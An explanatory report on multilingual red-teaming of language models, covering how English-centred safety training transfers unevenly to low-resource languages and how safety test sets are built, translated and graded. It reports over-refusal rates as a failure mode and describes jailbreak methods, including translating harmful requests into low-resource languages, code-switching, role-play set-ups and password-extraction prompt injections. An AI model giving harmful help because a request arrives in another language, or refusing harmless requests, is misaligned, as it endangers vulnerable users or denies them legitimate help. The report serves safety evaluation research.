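# Multilingual red-teaming and the weaker safety of language models outside English

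## Refusals, red-teaming and language resources

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. They do most of that training in English, although the same chatbots can converse in dozens of other languages. As a result, a chatbot can refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the same question in four languages, from a user who wanted to injure themselves without other people noticing. ChatGPT declined to help in English and Chinese but gave unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili.

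They were red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it behave badly. Their result dates from 2023, and newer chatbots do better on this kind of test. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) cites a 2026 replication by Marx and Dunaiski in which recent commercial models largely withstood single translated requests. Longer conversations in the same low-resource languages still drew harmful answers in roughly 42 to 71% of cases, depending on the model and the language. The 2023 case remains the simplest illustration of the problem because only the language of the request changed.

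### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of writing. An algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make its predictions more accurate. Much of the writing comes from the web. One of the most common sources is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new crawl of the web about once a month, usually with more than two billion pages. By its own count, 64% of large language models have trained on its data.

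A model that can predict this text has learned grammar, facts and many languages. It has also learned harmful instructions from the web, and at this stage it has no particular tendency to withhold them. Given a question, it produces text that would plausibly come next.

Safety training comes after a model has learned to predict web pages. Developers usually begin with example requests, each paired with the reply they want. For a harmful request, that reply is a refusal, perhaps with an explanation or an offer of other help. Harmless requests are paired with ordinary assistance, because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything. The model learns to predict these replies in much the same way. Next, it generates several answers to the same request, a person or another model picks the best one, and further training makes similar answers more likely.

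Safety training can be done without any Swahili. If the examples are in English, the developer is relying on cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned in one language shows up in another. Transfer happens when the model processes a Swahili request internally in much the same way as its English equivalent, so that training on the English request also affects the response to the Swahili one. But training on English examples doesn't check that this happens. It rewards the right behaviour on those examples, which a model can produce using a pattern that responds strongly to English phrasing and weakly to Swahili. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to models acquiring their languages in pretraining and the later safety stage not properly regulating them. Earlier in 2023, in work on jailbreaks in general, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had hypothesised a kind of failure that fits this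 gap. They called it mismatched generalisation, in which a model has abilities in an area where its safety training does not work effectively.

A model's internal activations provide some evidence that its habits may not carry over evenly between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied Qwen3-32B, a model from a Chinese lab. In each of 31 languages, they found a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that separates its normal assistant behaviour from its behaviour when playing a character. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity to the English direction was 0.911 for Spanish but only 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate measurements of the Swahili direction had a similarity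 of 0.886, so noise is unlikely to explain its difference from English. The study covers one model, and the direction concerns the assistant role in general, so the results make uneven transfer of refusals plausible but do not demonstrate it.

The obvious remedy is to add examples in Swahili, but these are scarce. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 safety datasets covering Hausa, Swahili or French, checking each language separately rather than relying on the number of languages a dataset claimed to cover. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili. A developer who wanted to fix the failure in the opening example would have had to commission new data or translate data from another language.

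### What the tests count

In a red-teaming study, researchers send a model a fixed list of prompts and grade the answers by hand or with a second language model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines, and a high rate is good when the prompts are harmful. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines because they resemble harmful ones, such as when a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program and gets a warning about violence.

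Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on three chatbots. Five prompts are harmful, and five are harmless but seem alarming at first.

| Chatbot | Five harmful prompts | Five harmless prompts | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses all five | Refuses all five | 0% | 100% |
| B | Refuses four, answers one unsafely | Answers all five | 20% | 0% |
| C | Replies incoherently to all five | Replies incoherently to all five | 0% | 0% |

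Judged by attack success rate alone, chatbot A is safer than B, but it is useless because it refuses everything, which shows only in its over-refusal rate. A developer who reported only the attack success rate could improve it by making the chatbot refuse more prompts. Chatbot C scores perfectly on both measures even though it understood none of the prompts. This shows only when the tester also looks at the refusal rate on harmful prompts, which is 100% for A, 80% for B and zero for C.

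A model can have a low attack success rate in a language simply because it does not understand the requests. When Deng and colleagues tested Llama2-chat, an open model from Meta, its attack success rate was 0.63% in English and 1.27% in Bengali, but about 41% of the Bengali replies were irrelevant or incoherent, compared with none of the English ones. Non-engagement of this kind offers little reassurance, because the next version of the model may well understand Bengali better. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), which covers ten models and seven languages, gives a separate label to replies in which the model states that it cannot recognise or read the language.

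*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts, based on tests of three fairly small open models in 23 languages. In English, Qwen2.5-7B refused 89.5% of harmful prompts and 0.4% of harmless ones. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of harmful prompts, its highest rate among the study's six low-resource languages, but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions that did not look harmful, which makes this a cruder failure than over-refusal in the strict sense. Refusal rates for harmful prompts alone would not reveal it.

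### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Researchers sort languages by how much text is available for training. Developers seldom publish the mixture of languages they train on, so researchers usually use a language's share of Common Crawl instead. Aziz and colleagues use the same thresholds that Deng and colleagues used earlier: above 1% is high-resource, 0.1 to 1% medium-resource and below 0.1% low-resource. The last column below gives their average across the three models.

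| Resource level | Share of Common Crawl | Languages tested by Aziz and colleagues | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese | 87.9% |
| Medium | 0.1–1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian | 78.9% |
| Low | Below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba | 43.9% |

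The amount of web text varies greatly between languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports that English made up 41.06% of pages in a 2026 crawl, German 5.98%, Korean 0.84%, Thai 0.37% and Khmer 0.009%. There were thus more than 4,000 English pages for each Khmer page, although language-identification software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. Common Crawl (2024) has acknowledged that its data has always leaned towards English, and has asked speakers of other languages to suggest websites for it to crawl. Africa has over 2,000 languages, which together supply less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026).

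A language is called "low-resource" when little text is available in it, even if it has many speakers. Bengali was in the low tier in 2023, although it had 285 million native speakers by Deng and colleagues' figure. Arabic accounts for 4.1% of the world's speakers but 0.7% of Common Crawl's pages, while English accounts for 18.5% of speakers and 42.1% of pages, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026).

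A language's resource tier can also change with the crawl and the criteria used. When Yoo and colleagues applied the same thresholds to a November 2024 crawl, Bengali was medium-resource and Indonesian high-resource, each one tier higher than in the 2023 study. Swahili is low-resource by web share, but Onuoha and colleagues class it as a middle case because more curated datasets are available for it than for Hausa. Burkert and colleagues keep Korean and Arabic in their top tier, although both have a smaller web share than Czech and Indonesian, reasoning that the leading labs put dedicated work into them. A company may also train on far more of its home language than the public web would suggest, as Yoo and colleagues suspect happened with Chinese in Qwen3.

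A language's resource tier is a rough guide to how a particular model will behave in it. Among the models that Aziz and colleagues tested, Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2% of harmful prompts in Swahili, while Llama-3.1-8B refused only 57.0% in Japanese, a high-resource language. Across the low-resource tier, refusal rates ranged from 28.8% (Qwen) to 70.3% (Gemma). In these results, resource level matters a good deal, and the choice of model matters about as much.

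### Unintended and deliberate exposure

A fourteen-year-old who speaks Swahili at home may ask a chatbot about self-harm in Swahili and, if its refusals are weak in that language, get a dangerous answer without trying to. Someone else may write in Swahili because the English request failed. Deng and colleagues called these situations unintentional and intentional, and tested them differently. For the unintentional case, they sent 315 harmful prompts, which native speakers had translated into nine languages, with nothing added. For the intentional case, they attached a jailbreak, a block of instructions designed to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

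With the plain prompts, attacks on ChatGPT succeeded less than 1% of the time in English, and on average 4.3% of the time in high-resource languages, 11.3% in medium-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource languages. Language made much less difference with the jailbreak attached. The success rate was already 72.1% in English, and the averages for the high, medium and low tiers were close together, at 81.9%, 81.5% and 79.4%.

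Attackers also benefit from switching languages because they can try several and need only one to work, whereas a user with one language faces only that language's failure rate. Deng and colleagues also scored their plain prompts this way, counting a success if any of the nine languages produced an unsafe answer. ChatGPT's rate rose from an average of 10.2% to 44.8%, and the rate for GPT-4, the stronger model at the time, rose from 6.0% to 27.3%. Both sets of figures describe the same answers, so anyone quoting one needs to know whether it applies to a user with one language or an attacker who can try all nine.

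Newer work gives a further reason to separate direct harmful requests from adversarial prompts, since their results can differ from English in opposite directions. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), direct harmful requests mostly drew more harmful answers outside English. Translated adversarial prompts, many of them long role-play set-ups, drew less harmful answers in every language tested, and in Bengali refusals rose by 27.8 percentage points for one model and 41.1 for another. The paper attributes this to the models following elaborate role-play less competently in other languages, which is different from behaving more safely. Part of the drop in harmfulness may also come from a length limit that cut off more of the non-English answers. A study that pooled both kinds of prompt could find no gap, because the models' poorer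 handling of the attacks would offset the greater harm to ordinary users.

One view of the evidence is that safety training done in English does not carry over reliably to other languages, and that the safety gap is wide and grows as a language's share of training text shrinks. A second view is that the gap varies so much between models, and depends so heavily on translation, grading and replies that don't engage with the prompt, that the tests themselves create part of it. A third is that the worst failures involve local harms, laws and ways of speaking, which prompts translated from English miss however carefully the answers are graded.

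## How multilingual red-team test sets are built

All three views rest on scores from test sets, most of which began as lists of English prompts. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, surveyed 37 benchmarks (test sets with a fixed scoring method) published between 2019 and 2026. Native speakers produced all the material for eight. Two consist entirely of translations from English, two consist entirely of machine-generated text, and the other 25 mix these sources. Nine of the ten benchmarks that test general language ability concentrate on low-resource languages, compared with only seven of the 27 that test safety. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, also name dataset availability and evaluation bias as problems for the field.

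To build a test set, researchers choose which harms to cover, write or collect prompts, translate them and check the translations. They or other researchers then run models on the prompts and grade the answers. One mild prompt can illustrate each step: a user says they are 14 and asks how to buy alcohol.

### Choosing harms and writing prompts

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) built XSafety, the test set in *All Languages Matter*, around 14 safety issues, with 200 prompts for each. Seven of the issues are ordinary kinds of harmful content, such as insults and crime. Six are forms of attack, such as telling the model to play a role, and the last tests common sense about physical danger. The alcohol prompt would go under crime, but another scheme might put it under health or child safety, and the choice affects the grading. A model that answers only that shops will ask for identification doesn't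 enable a crime, but a grader concerned with a child's health might expect more.

Most test-set builders take their harm categories from lists that Western companies and regulators drew up. Mustafa and Wu scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on up to nine features, and the safety benchmarks averaged 0.81 on whether their harm categories were derived locally. These scores are rough. When the second author rescored 12 benchmarks, the two authors agreed exactly on only 51% of the scores, although 92% were within one point.

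Few builders write their prompts from scratch. Deng and colleagues built MultiJail from 15 prompts in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, keeping only the first sentence of each conversation. The set is easy to translate, but it cannot test how models respond when a harmful request emerges gradually. Wang and colleagues avoided the OpenAI and Anthropic material because models might already have trained on it, and took 13 of their 14 safety issues from a Chinese test set.

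Test sets also need harmless prompts to measure over-refusal. The alcohol prompt could be paired with one in which a 14-year-old asks why shops won't sell alcohol to people their age. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the combination of a young user and the word "alcohol". According to Mustafa and Wu, only five of the 27 safety benchmarks measure over-refusal systematically.

### Putting the prompts into other languages

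Machine translation is the cheapest method. Wang and colleagues ran their prompts through Google Translate and paid professional translators about $3,000 to proofread them in two rounds. The translators changed 15.5% of the text in the first round and 3.4% in the second. Some of these changes adapted a prompt to another culture, so the first figure is an upper estimate of the translation error rate. Wang and colleagues also removed prompts tied to China, such as one about migrants in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. This made the prompts more comparable between languages but left out the local content.

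Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate the MultiJail prompts instead. A second group of native speakers checked a sample of the translations, with a target pass rate above 97%. Later researchers still found translation errors in the set. Human translation is most useful for languages such as Javanese, which have less text available for training translation software. But it is slow, which helps explain why MultiJail is so small.

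*LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) introduced M-ALERT, which covers English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. All five are high-resource languages, so a difference in safety between them is unlikely to come from a shortage of training text. One model's overall safety score ranged from 76.1 to 86.8 across the five languages, while another's stayed between 62.5 and 63.8. A test set like this can reveal inconsistent safety across the languages that developers serve best, but it provides no evidence about low-resource languages such as Swahili.

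Translated sets change only the language of a request, but the same request can mean something different in another country. In Germany, people can buy beer at 16, so if the user in the alcohol prompt were 16 instead of 14, a faithful German translation would be a question about something legal. In Iran, alcohol is illegal for most people at any age, so a Farsi answer that said only that the user was too young would be misleading. A grader working from the English prompt would probably still pass it.

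Transcreation tries to deal with this. A version of the alcohol prompt for Kenya might ask about chang'aa, a spirit that people often sell from their homes, where nobody asks for identification. LinguaSafe, which Ning and colleagues published in 2025, combines native material with translation and transcreation. According to the bibliography of *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), it has 45,000 entries in 12 languages. A language model rewrote machine translations, and people then refined them. Mustafa and Wu report that this cut the translation error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. They also point out that LinguaSafe's harm categories are still Western in origin. Professional transcreation is also expensive. Another project, RTP-LX, paid $19 to $54 an hour for work in 28 languages. If a model handles the chang'aa prompt worse than the English one, the cause could be the language,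 the drink or the setting.

For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts in their own languages for a set called Aya Red-teaming. The writers translated each prompt into English and labelled the harm "global" if people anywhere would recognise it, or "local" if recognising it takes cultural or historical knowledge. One local prompt in Filipino is based on the premise that the Badjao, an indigenous group, should not receive an education. Someone who doesn't know that schools in the Philippines have left this group out might not see how harmful the question is.

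About a third of the prompts are labeled local, from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. English has one of the highest shares, at 42%, so the label may partly reflect how each group of writers understood it. The writers may also have differed in how harmful they made their prompts, so a higher failure rate in Hindi than in Russian could be due to more harmful prompts in Hindi. To compare languages directly, Aakanksha and colleagues made a second set by machine-translating the English prompts.

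A test set written by native speakers may still not represent everyone who speaks the language. AraSafe has 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but Mustafa and Wu note that about two thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. Processing can also make prompts less like what native speakers wrote. The Hindi writers for Aya Red-teaming typed in Latin letters, as many people do online, and the researchers converted their prompts to Hindi script with Google Translate.

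| Test set | Size | Languages | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | 2,800 prompts per language | 10, including English, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali | Differences between widely spoken languages on the same request | Local harms, and languages with few speakers |
| MultiJail | 315 prompts per language | English and 9 others, three from each resource tier | Differences between resource tiers | Local harms, and small differences between languages |
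| M-ALERT | About 15,000 prompts per language | 5 European languages | Inconsistency between high-resource languages | Anything specific to medium- and low-resource languages |
| LinguaSafe | 45,000 entries in all | 12, including Arabic, Thai, Bengali and Malay | Unsafe answers and over-refusal on more natural prompts | Harms that don't fit Western categories |
| Aya Red-teaming | 7,419 prompts in all | English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Serbian, Filipino | Local harms that native speakers thought of | The effect of language alone, except in its translated version |

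### Prompts that mix languages

Code-switching, or mixing languages, is common. A teenager in Nairobi might give their age in Swahili and ask about alcohol in English. But 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's survey cover only standard written varieties. One exception is CSRT, a 2025 set by Yoo, Yang and Lee, which mixes up to ten languages in a single prompt. Attacks succeeded 46.7% more often with these prompts than with English ones. Hardly anyone writes in ten languages at once, so the figure is better evidence about attackers than about ordinary bilingual users. The harmless prompts in the same work are closer to everyday concerns, and a filter designed to block statistically unusual text stopped 97.9% of the code-switched ones and 87.1% of the Bengali ones.

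Researchers have also tested whether it matters which part of a prompt is in which language. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (October 2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues divided harmful prompts into the request (what the user wants the assistant to do) and the operation (the harmful activity). In the alcohol prompt, "tell me how to" would be the request and "buy alcohol" the operation. Each part could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine versions of every prompt, and the remaining words stayed in English. They mainly compared a version with only the request translated to one with only the operation translated. Both contain the same two languages, so a benchmark that recorded only the languages present would treat them as equivalent.

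Across 190 prompts, Mistral Small 4 refused 13.7 percentage points more often when the request was in Spanish than when the operation was in Spanish. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a difference of about 5 points in both Spanish and Chinese, and DeepSeek showed one only in Spanish, but none of these differences remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the prompts in all nine versions. The effect therefore depends on the model. Its cause is unclear because the operation is usually the longer part, so translating it also puts more of the prompt into the other language.

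### Checking the translations

A fluent translation can still remove what makes a prompt a safety test. If the translation of the alcohol prompt omits the user's age, 14, the prompt becomes an adult's question about shopping. If it changes "buy" to "learn about", the prompt could be a question for a school project.

Builders increasingly translate test sets with language models that have had safety training themselves. SafetyBench, a test set in Chinese and English, switched to Baidu Translate after ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe material and altered other parts. Dropping the refused prompts would make the translated test milder, so models would look safer in that language.

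*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* describes a procedure for catching such failures. The researchers translated seven English datasets, covering safety, ordinary conversation and mathematics, into 11 languages. To choose a translation method, they had a reasoning model draft three sets of instructions, one prioritizing format, one meaning and one fluency. They tried each set with five translation models on 70 Thai items, then chose the meaning-first instructions and GPT-5-mini, which produced 68 usable translations. GPT-5.1 managed all 70, but using it for the whole collection would have cost about $145 instead of $97.

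The builders tracked repairs in two of the sets, where 978 of 6,820 translations failed the automatic checks, for example because part of a conversation was missing. A second model retranslated these from the English originals, and after several rounds only four were still missing. The checks mostly concerned format, however, and language-detection software later found that 274 translations across the collection, 1.2% of those it examined, were still in English.

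To check whether the translations kept the meaning, the builders used another model, Gemma-3-12B, to label each version of a safety prompt separately as harmful or harmless. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% harmless after translation. However, it also disagreed with the datasets' own labels on 11.3% of the English prompts, which had not been translated. When given the original and the translation together, it rated 99.6% of the translations as keeping the meaning. No bilingual reviewers had confirmed this when the paper appeared, so the true error rate is unknown.

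Automatic checks can also change what a test covers. Zhou and colleagues used a model to discard prompts that had lost their original intent. It rejected 24 English copyright prompts that nobody had altered, and none of the 28 copyright prompts that reached this stage were kept. Also lost were 14 of the 17 prompts on chemical and biological harms, for which the model often returned no verdict. The results therefore mostly cover other kinds of harm.

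The builders tested the finished collection on two models, which failed in opposite ways. On XSTest, a set designed to measure over-refusal, Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Its rate was significantly lower than in English in nine of the 11 other languages. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts at a fairly stable rate across languages, but it refused 6.4% of the safe prompts in English and 13.0% to 23.7% in the others. A 14-year-old writing in Turkish rather than English would thus be more likely to get help buying alcohol from Llama, and more likely to be refused by Qwen when asking why shops check ages. A language gap can therefore take either form, but both models are small by current standards, so the results don't establish which form is more common in the chatbots people use now.

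### Running the models

A chatbot's answer usually involves some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model picks its most likely next word each time, which makes results easier to reproduce. Deng and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both ran their main tests at temperature 0, but most people use chatbots at higher settings. If a chatbot refuses the alcohol prompt eight times out of ten and gives unsafe advice the other two, a single run records either a success or a failure, and the 20% risk appears only over repeated runs. Some of this noise averages out over hundreds of prompts, but a set with only a few prompts on underage drinking could still rank two languages in the wrong order by chance.

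The limit on answer length can also affect results, because an answer that begins with a warning and becomes harmful later can look safe if it is cut off early. In earlier tests by Zhou and colleagues, a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) cut off 10% of one model's answers, more often for some language combinations than for others. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced the share to 0.8%.

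### Grading the answers

An ideal answer to the alcohol prompt might explain that shops can't sell to a 14-year-old and offer to talk about pressure from friends. Graders would count this as a refusal. An answer that mentions the law but then suggests ways around it is unsafe. If the model responds to the Swahili version by describing how brewers make beer, that is non-engagement. A clear refusal in English is harder to classify, because it is safe but may be no use to a child who wrote in Swahili.

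Grading thousands of such answers by hand is expensive, so most researchers use an LLM judge and check a sample of its verdicts against those of human graders. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4, which in their pilot study agreed with human graders with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT, which was also one of the models under test. Human graders found it correct in 88.5% of 1,400 cases. On 100 answers where ChatGPT and GPT-4 disagreed, ChatGPT was right 76 times, mainly because GPT-4, the more capable model, had marked 70 safe answers as unsafe.

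Both teams translated the answers into English before passing them to the judge. This lets the judge work in its strongest language, but the extra translation step could make a confused answer more coherent or lose a harmful detail.

Some judgements are also harder than others. Zhou and colleagues had people grade 185 answers and compared their grades with those of two LLM judges. The judges matched the human verdict on refusal for 182 and 183 answers, and on whether the answer was unsafe for 178 and 177. The choice of judge had a much larger effect in their pilot study, where one judge rated 6.4% of Gemini's answers unsafe and the other rated 17.4% of the same answers unsafe, possibly because the two required different amounts of practical detail. The differences between prompt versions changed much less between judges. Comparisons between languages may therefore be more reliable than the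 absolute rates, provided that the judge makes similar mistakes in each language.

### The joint exercise by government AI institutes

An exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute tested whether judges make similar mistakes across languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the tests, which ran until about February 2025. Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK also took part. The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The report doesn't identify which model produced which results.

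The full test had 699 prompts from three existing sets: 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, 148 on privacy and 251 on jailbreaking. The alcohol prompt would have fitted under non-violent crime. The jailbreaking prompts were mostly prompt injections, in which one instruction is meant to override another, for instance to make the model reveal a secret password. The participants used human translators and software to translate more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise, and native speakers checked the results.

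Each model answered each prompt once, apart from some repeat runs in English and Japanese to check consistency. An LLM judge and human graders then decided whether each answer was acceptable (safe and relevant) and whether it was a refusal. Where they disagreed, the published scores use the human grader's decision.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within roughly 10 to 15% of it. The gap varied with the type of harm:

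- Jailbreaking had the weakest results in every language, especially outside English. At least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. In Japan's own analysis, prompt injections succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%.
- Intellectual property had the strongest results in most languages.
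- In privacy, English did worse than several other languages. It was about 8 points behind the best language for one model and 14 points behind for the other.

These differences can cancel out in an average. The average gap between French and English was only about one point, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injections. The Cantonese test contained only privacy and intellectual property prompts, so its fairly good results don't cover the category in which other languages did worst.

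Translation caused some of the problems. The translators had instructions to leave personal names unchanged, which put Latin letters in the middle of Farsi text and may have confused the models. In Malay, a request to forge someone's handwriting became a request to copy it, which sounds much more innocent. One Cantonese prompt was about the copyright of a T. S. Eliot poem, but the Canadian grader pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The models also often answered in the wrong language. One replied in English to 62% of the Japanese prompts from the largest set, and one gave more than three quarters of its answers to Telugu prompts in English.

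The judge disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The most common cause was answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge often accepted. The judge would probably have passed the answer that told a 14-year-old about the law and then suggested ways around it.

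Japan's detailed figures show how much this can distort a result. They cover 400 answers from each model.

| | Unacceptable answers, human graders | Unacceptable answers, LLM judge | Refusals, human graders | Refusals, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 81 | 41 | 152 | 67 |
| Second model | 30 | 11 | 224 | 150 |

The judge's only safety errors were accepting answers that a person had marked unacceptable. It marked about 10% of the first model's answers unacceptable, compared with 20% in the human ratings. It also missed more than half of that model's refusals. In Farsi, it tended to miss refusals unless they came at the start of an answer, and Farsi answers often explain first and decline later, perhaps because a flat refusal can seem rude. Refusals are therefore not always easier to grade than safety, although they were for Zhou and colleagues, who used newer judges and only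 three languages.

The judge also made mistakes when the task required local knowledge or close reading. When asked what to do about a neighbour making unlicensed firearms, a model advised the user in English to avoid contact and report it, but in Farsi it suggested talking to the neighbour. The judge accepted both answers. In a French test, a model named the password it had been told to protect while denying that it was the password, and the judge concluded that the secret was safe.

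The human grades also have weaknesses. Most languages had few graders, and Telugu had only one. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The graders could also see the judge's verdict while grading, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. If so, the published disagreement rates understate how often the judge was wrong.

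## The view that English safety training does not carry over

The case for this view started with *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), which tested GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, on harmful English prompts translated into other languages. The attack success rate was 79% with the low-resource languages combined. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, reports that the rate stayed below 15% in high-resource languages, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that it was under 1% in English.

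"Combined" means that an unsafe answer in any one of the low-resource languages counted as a success, so the rate for each language can be far below 79%. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 30% of prompts in each of four languages, and failures in each language are independent of those in the others. The chance that a prompt gets a safe answer in all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, so the combined rate is 76%.

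The same prompts tend to succeed in several languages, which lowers the combined rate a little. When Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with plain prompts, the attack success rate averaged 10.16% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The combined rate for the three was 22.86%, compared with about 27% if the failures had been unrelated. Papers that cite the 79% often leave out that it is a combined rate, so readers can mistake it for the risk to an ordinary Zulu or Swahili speaker.

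Yong, Menghini and Bach also argued that the attack was cheap. Google charged two cents to translate 1,000 characters, and its software already covered 77 low-resource languages. They found that GPT-4 could write well enough in a low-resource language for its answers to do harm, so poor fluency offered little protection.

The results of Deng and colleagues are a better guide for ordinary users. With plain prompts, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 0.95% of the time in English, 3.60% in high-resource languages, 4.13% in medium-resource languages and 10.16% in low-resource languages. The rate in low-resource languages was thus about three times the rate in high-resource ones, and the ratio for ChatGPT was similar. For GPT-4, almost all of the increase from high- to low-resource languages came between the medium- and low-resource groups. Bengali had particularly high rates, at 12.7% for GPT-4 and 28.25%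 for ChatGPT.

They had first run a smaller trial on ChatGPT, using 15 prompts translated into 30 languages with Google Translate. The average unsafe rate rose from about 11% in the high tier to 55% in the low tier. Those prompts were harder because their writers had designed them to get past safety training. In the main test, which used human translations, the unsafe rates were much lower but still rose from the high tier to the low tier, so machine translation alone can't have caused the increase.

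### Ten models in 79 languages

OpenAI has long since replaced the models in both studies. A much larger study, *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, October 2026), compared ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages.

Migone counted only prompts that a model had answered safely in English. If a model answers 90 of 100 harmful prompts safely in English, and 27 of those 90 get unsafe answers in language L, the bypass rate for L is 27 divided by 90, or 30%. The ten prompts with unsafe English answers are excluded, so unsafe answers to them in L are not attributed to the change of language. Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

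A bypass rate can differ from the gap in attack success rate between languages, though. In the example, suppose that eight of the ten excluded prompts also get unsafe answers in L. The model's attack success rate is then 10% in English and 35% in L, a gap of 25 points. The bypass rate is higher than the gap because it does not count the two prompts that got unsafe answers in English but safe ones in L.

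Chance can also produce a bypass rate where no gap exists. A model that gave unsafe answers to a random 10% of prompts in any language would answer about nine of the 90 unsafely in L, a bypass rate of 10%. Chance alone would produce a rate of 21.9% only if a model were unsafe about that often in English too, as some of the ten may have been. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), an earlier account of what appears to be the same evaluation, sorts the models into four groups. In the most vulnerable group, the rate of unsafe answers was 20 to 25 percentage points higher in the low-resource languages than in English. In the other groups it was higher by about 15 points, 6 to 9 points, and under 6 points, and the models in the last group had high unsafe rates in all languages.

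Welo Data, a division of the translation company Welocalize, sells multilingual training data for AI, so evidence that models need more safety data in more languages is good for its business. A press release from Welo Data (2026) identifies Migone as its vice president of research and innovation. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the method, which has some weak points. The evaluation used commercial machine translation, with people checking samples, and an automated grader for more than 210,000 answers. That is roughly 270 prompts per model in each language, including controversial and safe prompts as well as harmful ones.

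Migone's paper is more cautious than the company's publicity. Migone acknowledges that the languages with the highest bypass rates also tend to have degenerate translations, in which the software's output breaks down. A garbled prompt can hide a harmful request from the model and confuse whoever grades the answer. The ranking of languages by bypass rate therefore can't be read as a ranking of how well safety training carries over. However, the models differed in which languages they handled worst, and Migone found that these differences remained under every control. Poor translation is unlikely to explain them because every model received the same prompts.

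The ranking of models is also unreliable. Migone tried three ways of deciding which prompts count as safe in English, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank across the three methods, even though their answers stayed the same. These rates are therefore a poor basis for choosing between two chatbots.

The differences between language families are similarly hard to interpret. According to Welo Data, the odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90% higher in Niger-Congo languages (such as Swahili and Yoruba) and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If 25% of answers in an Indo-European language were unsafe, the rate in these languages would be about 35 to 39%. Word order made no meaningful difference, and the company concluded that the pattern follows how much data is available. That may be right, but translation software learns from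 the same scarce text, so the prompts are also likely to be worse in languages the model has seen little of.

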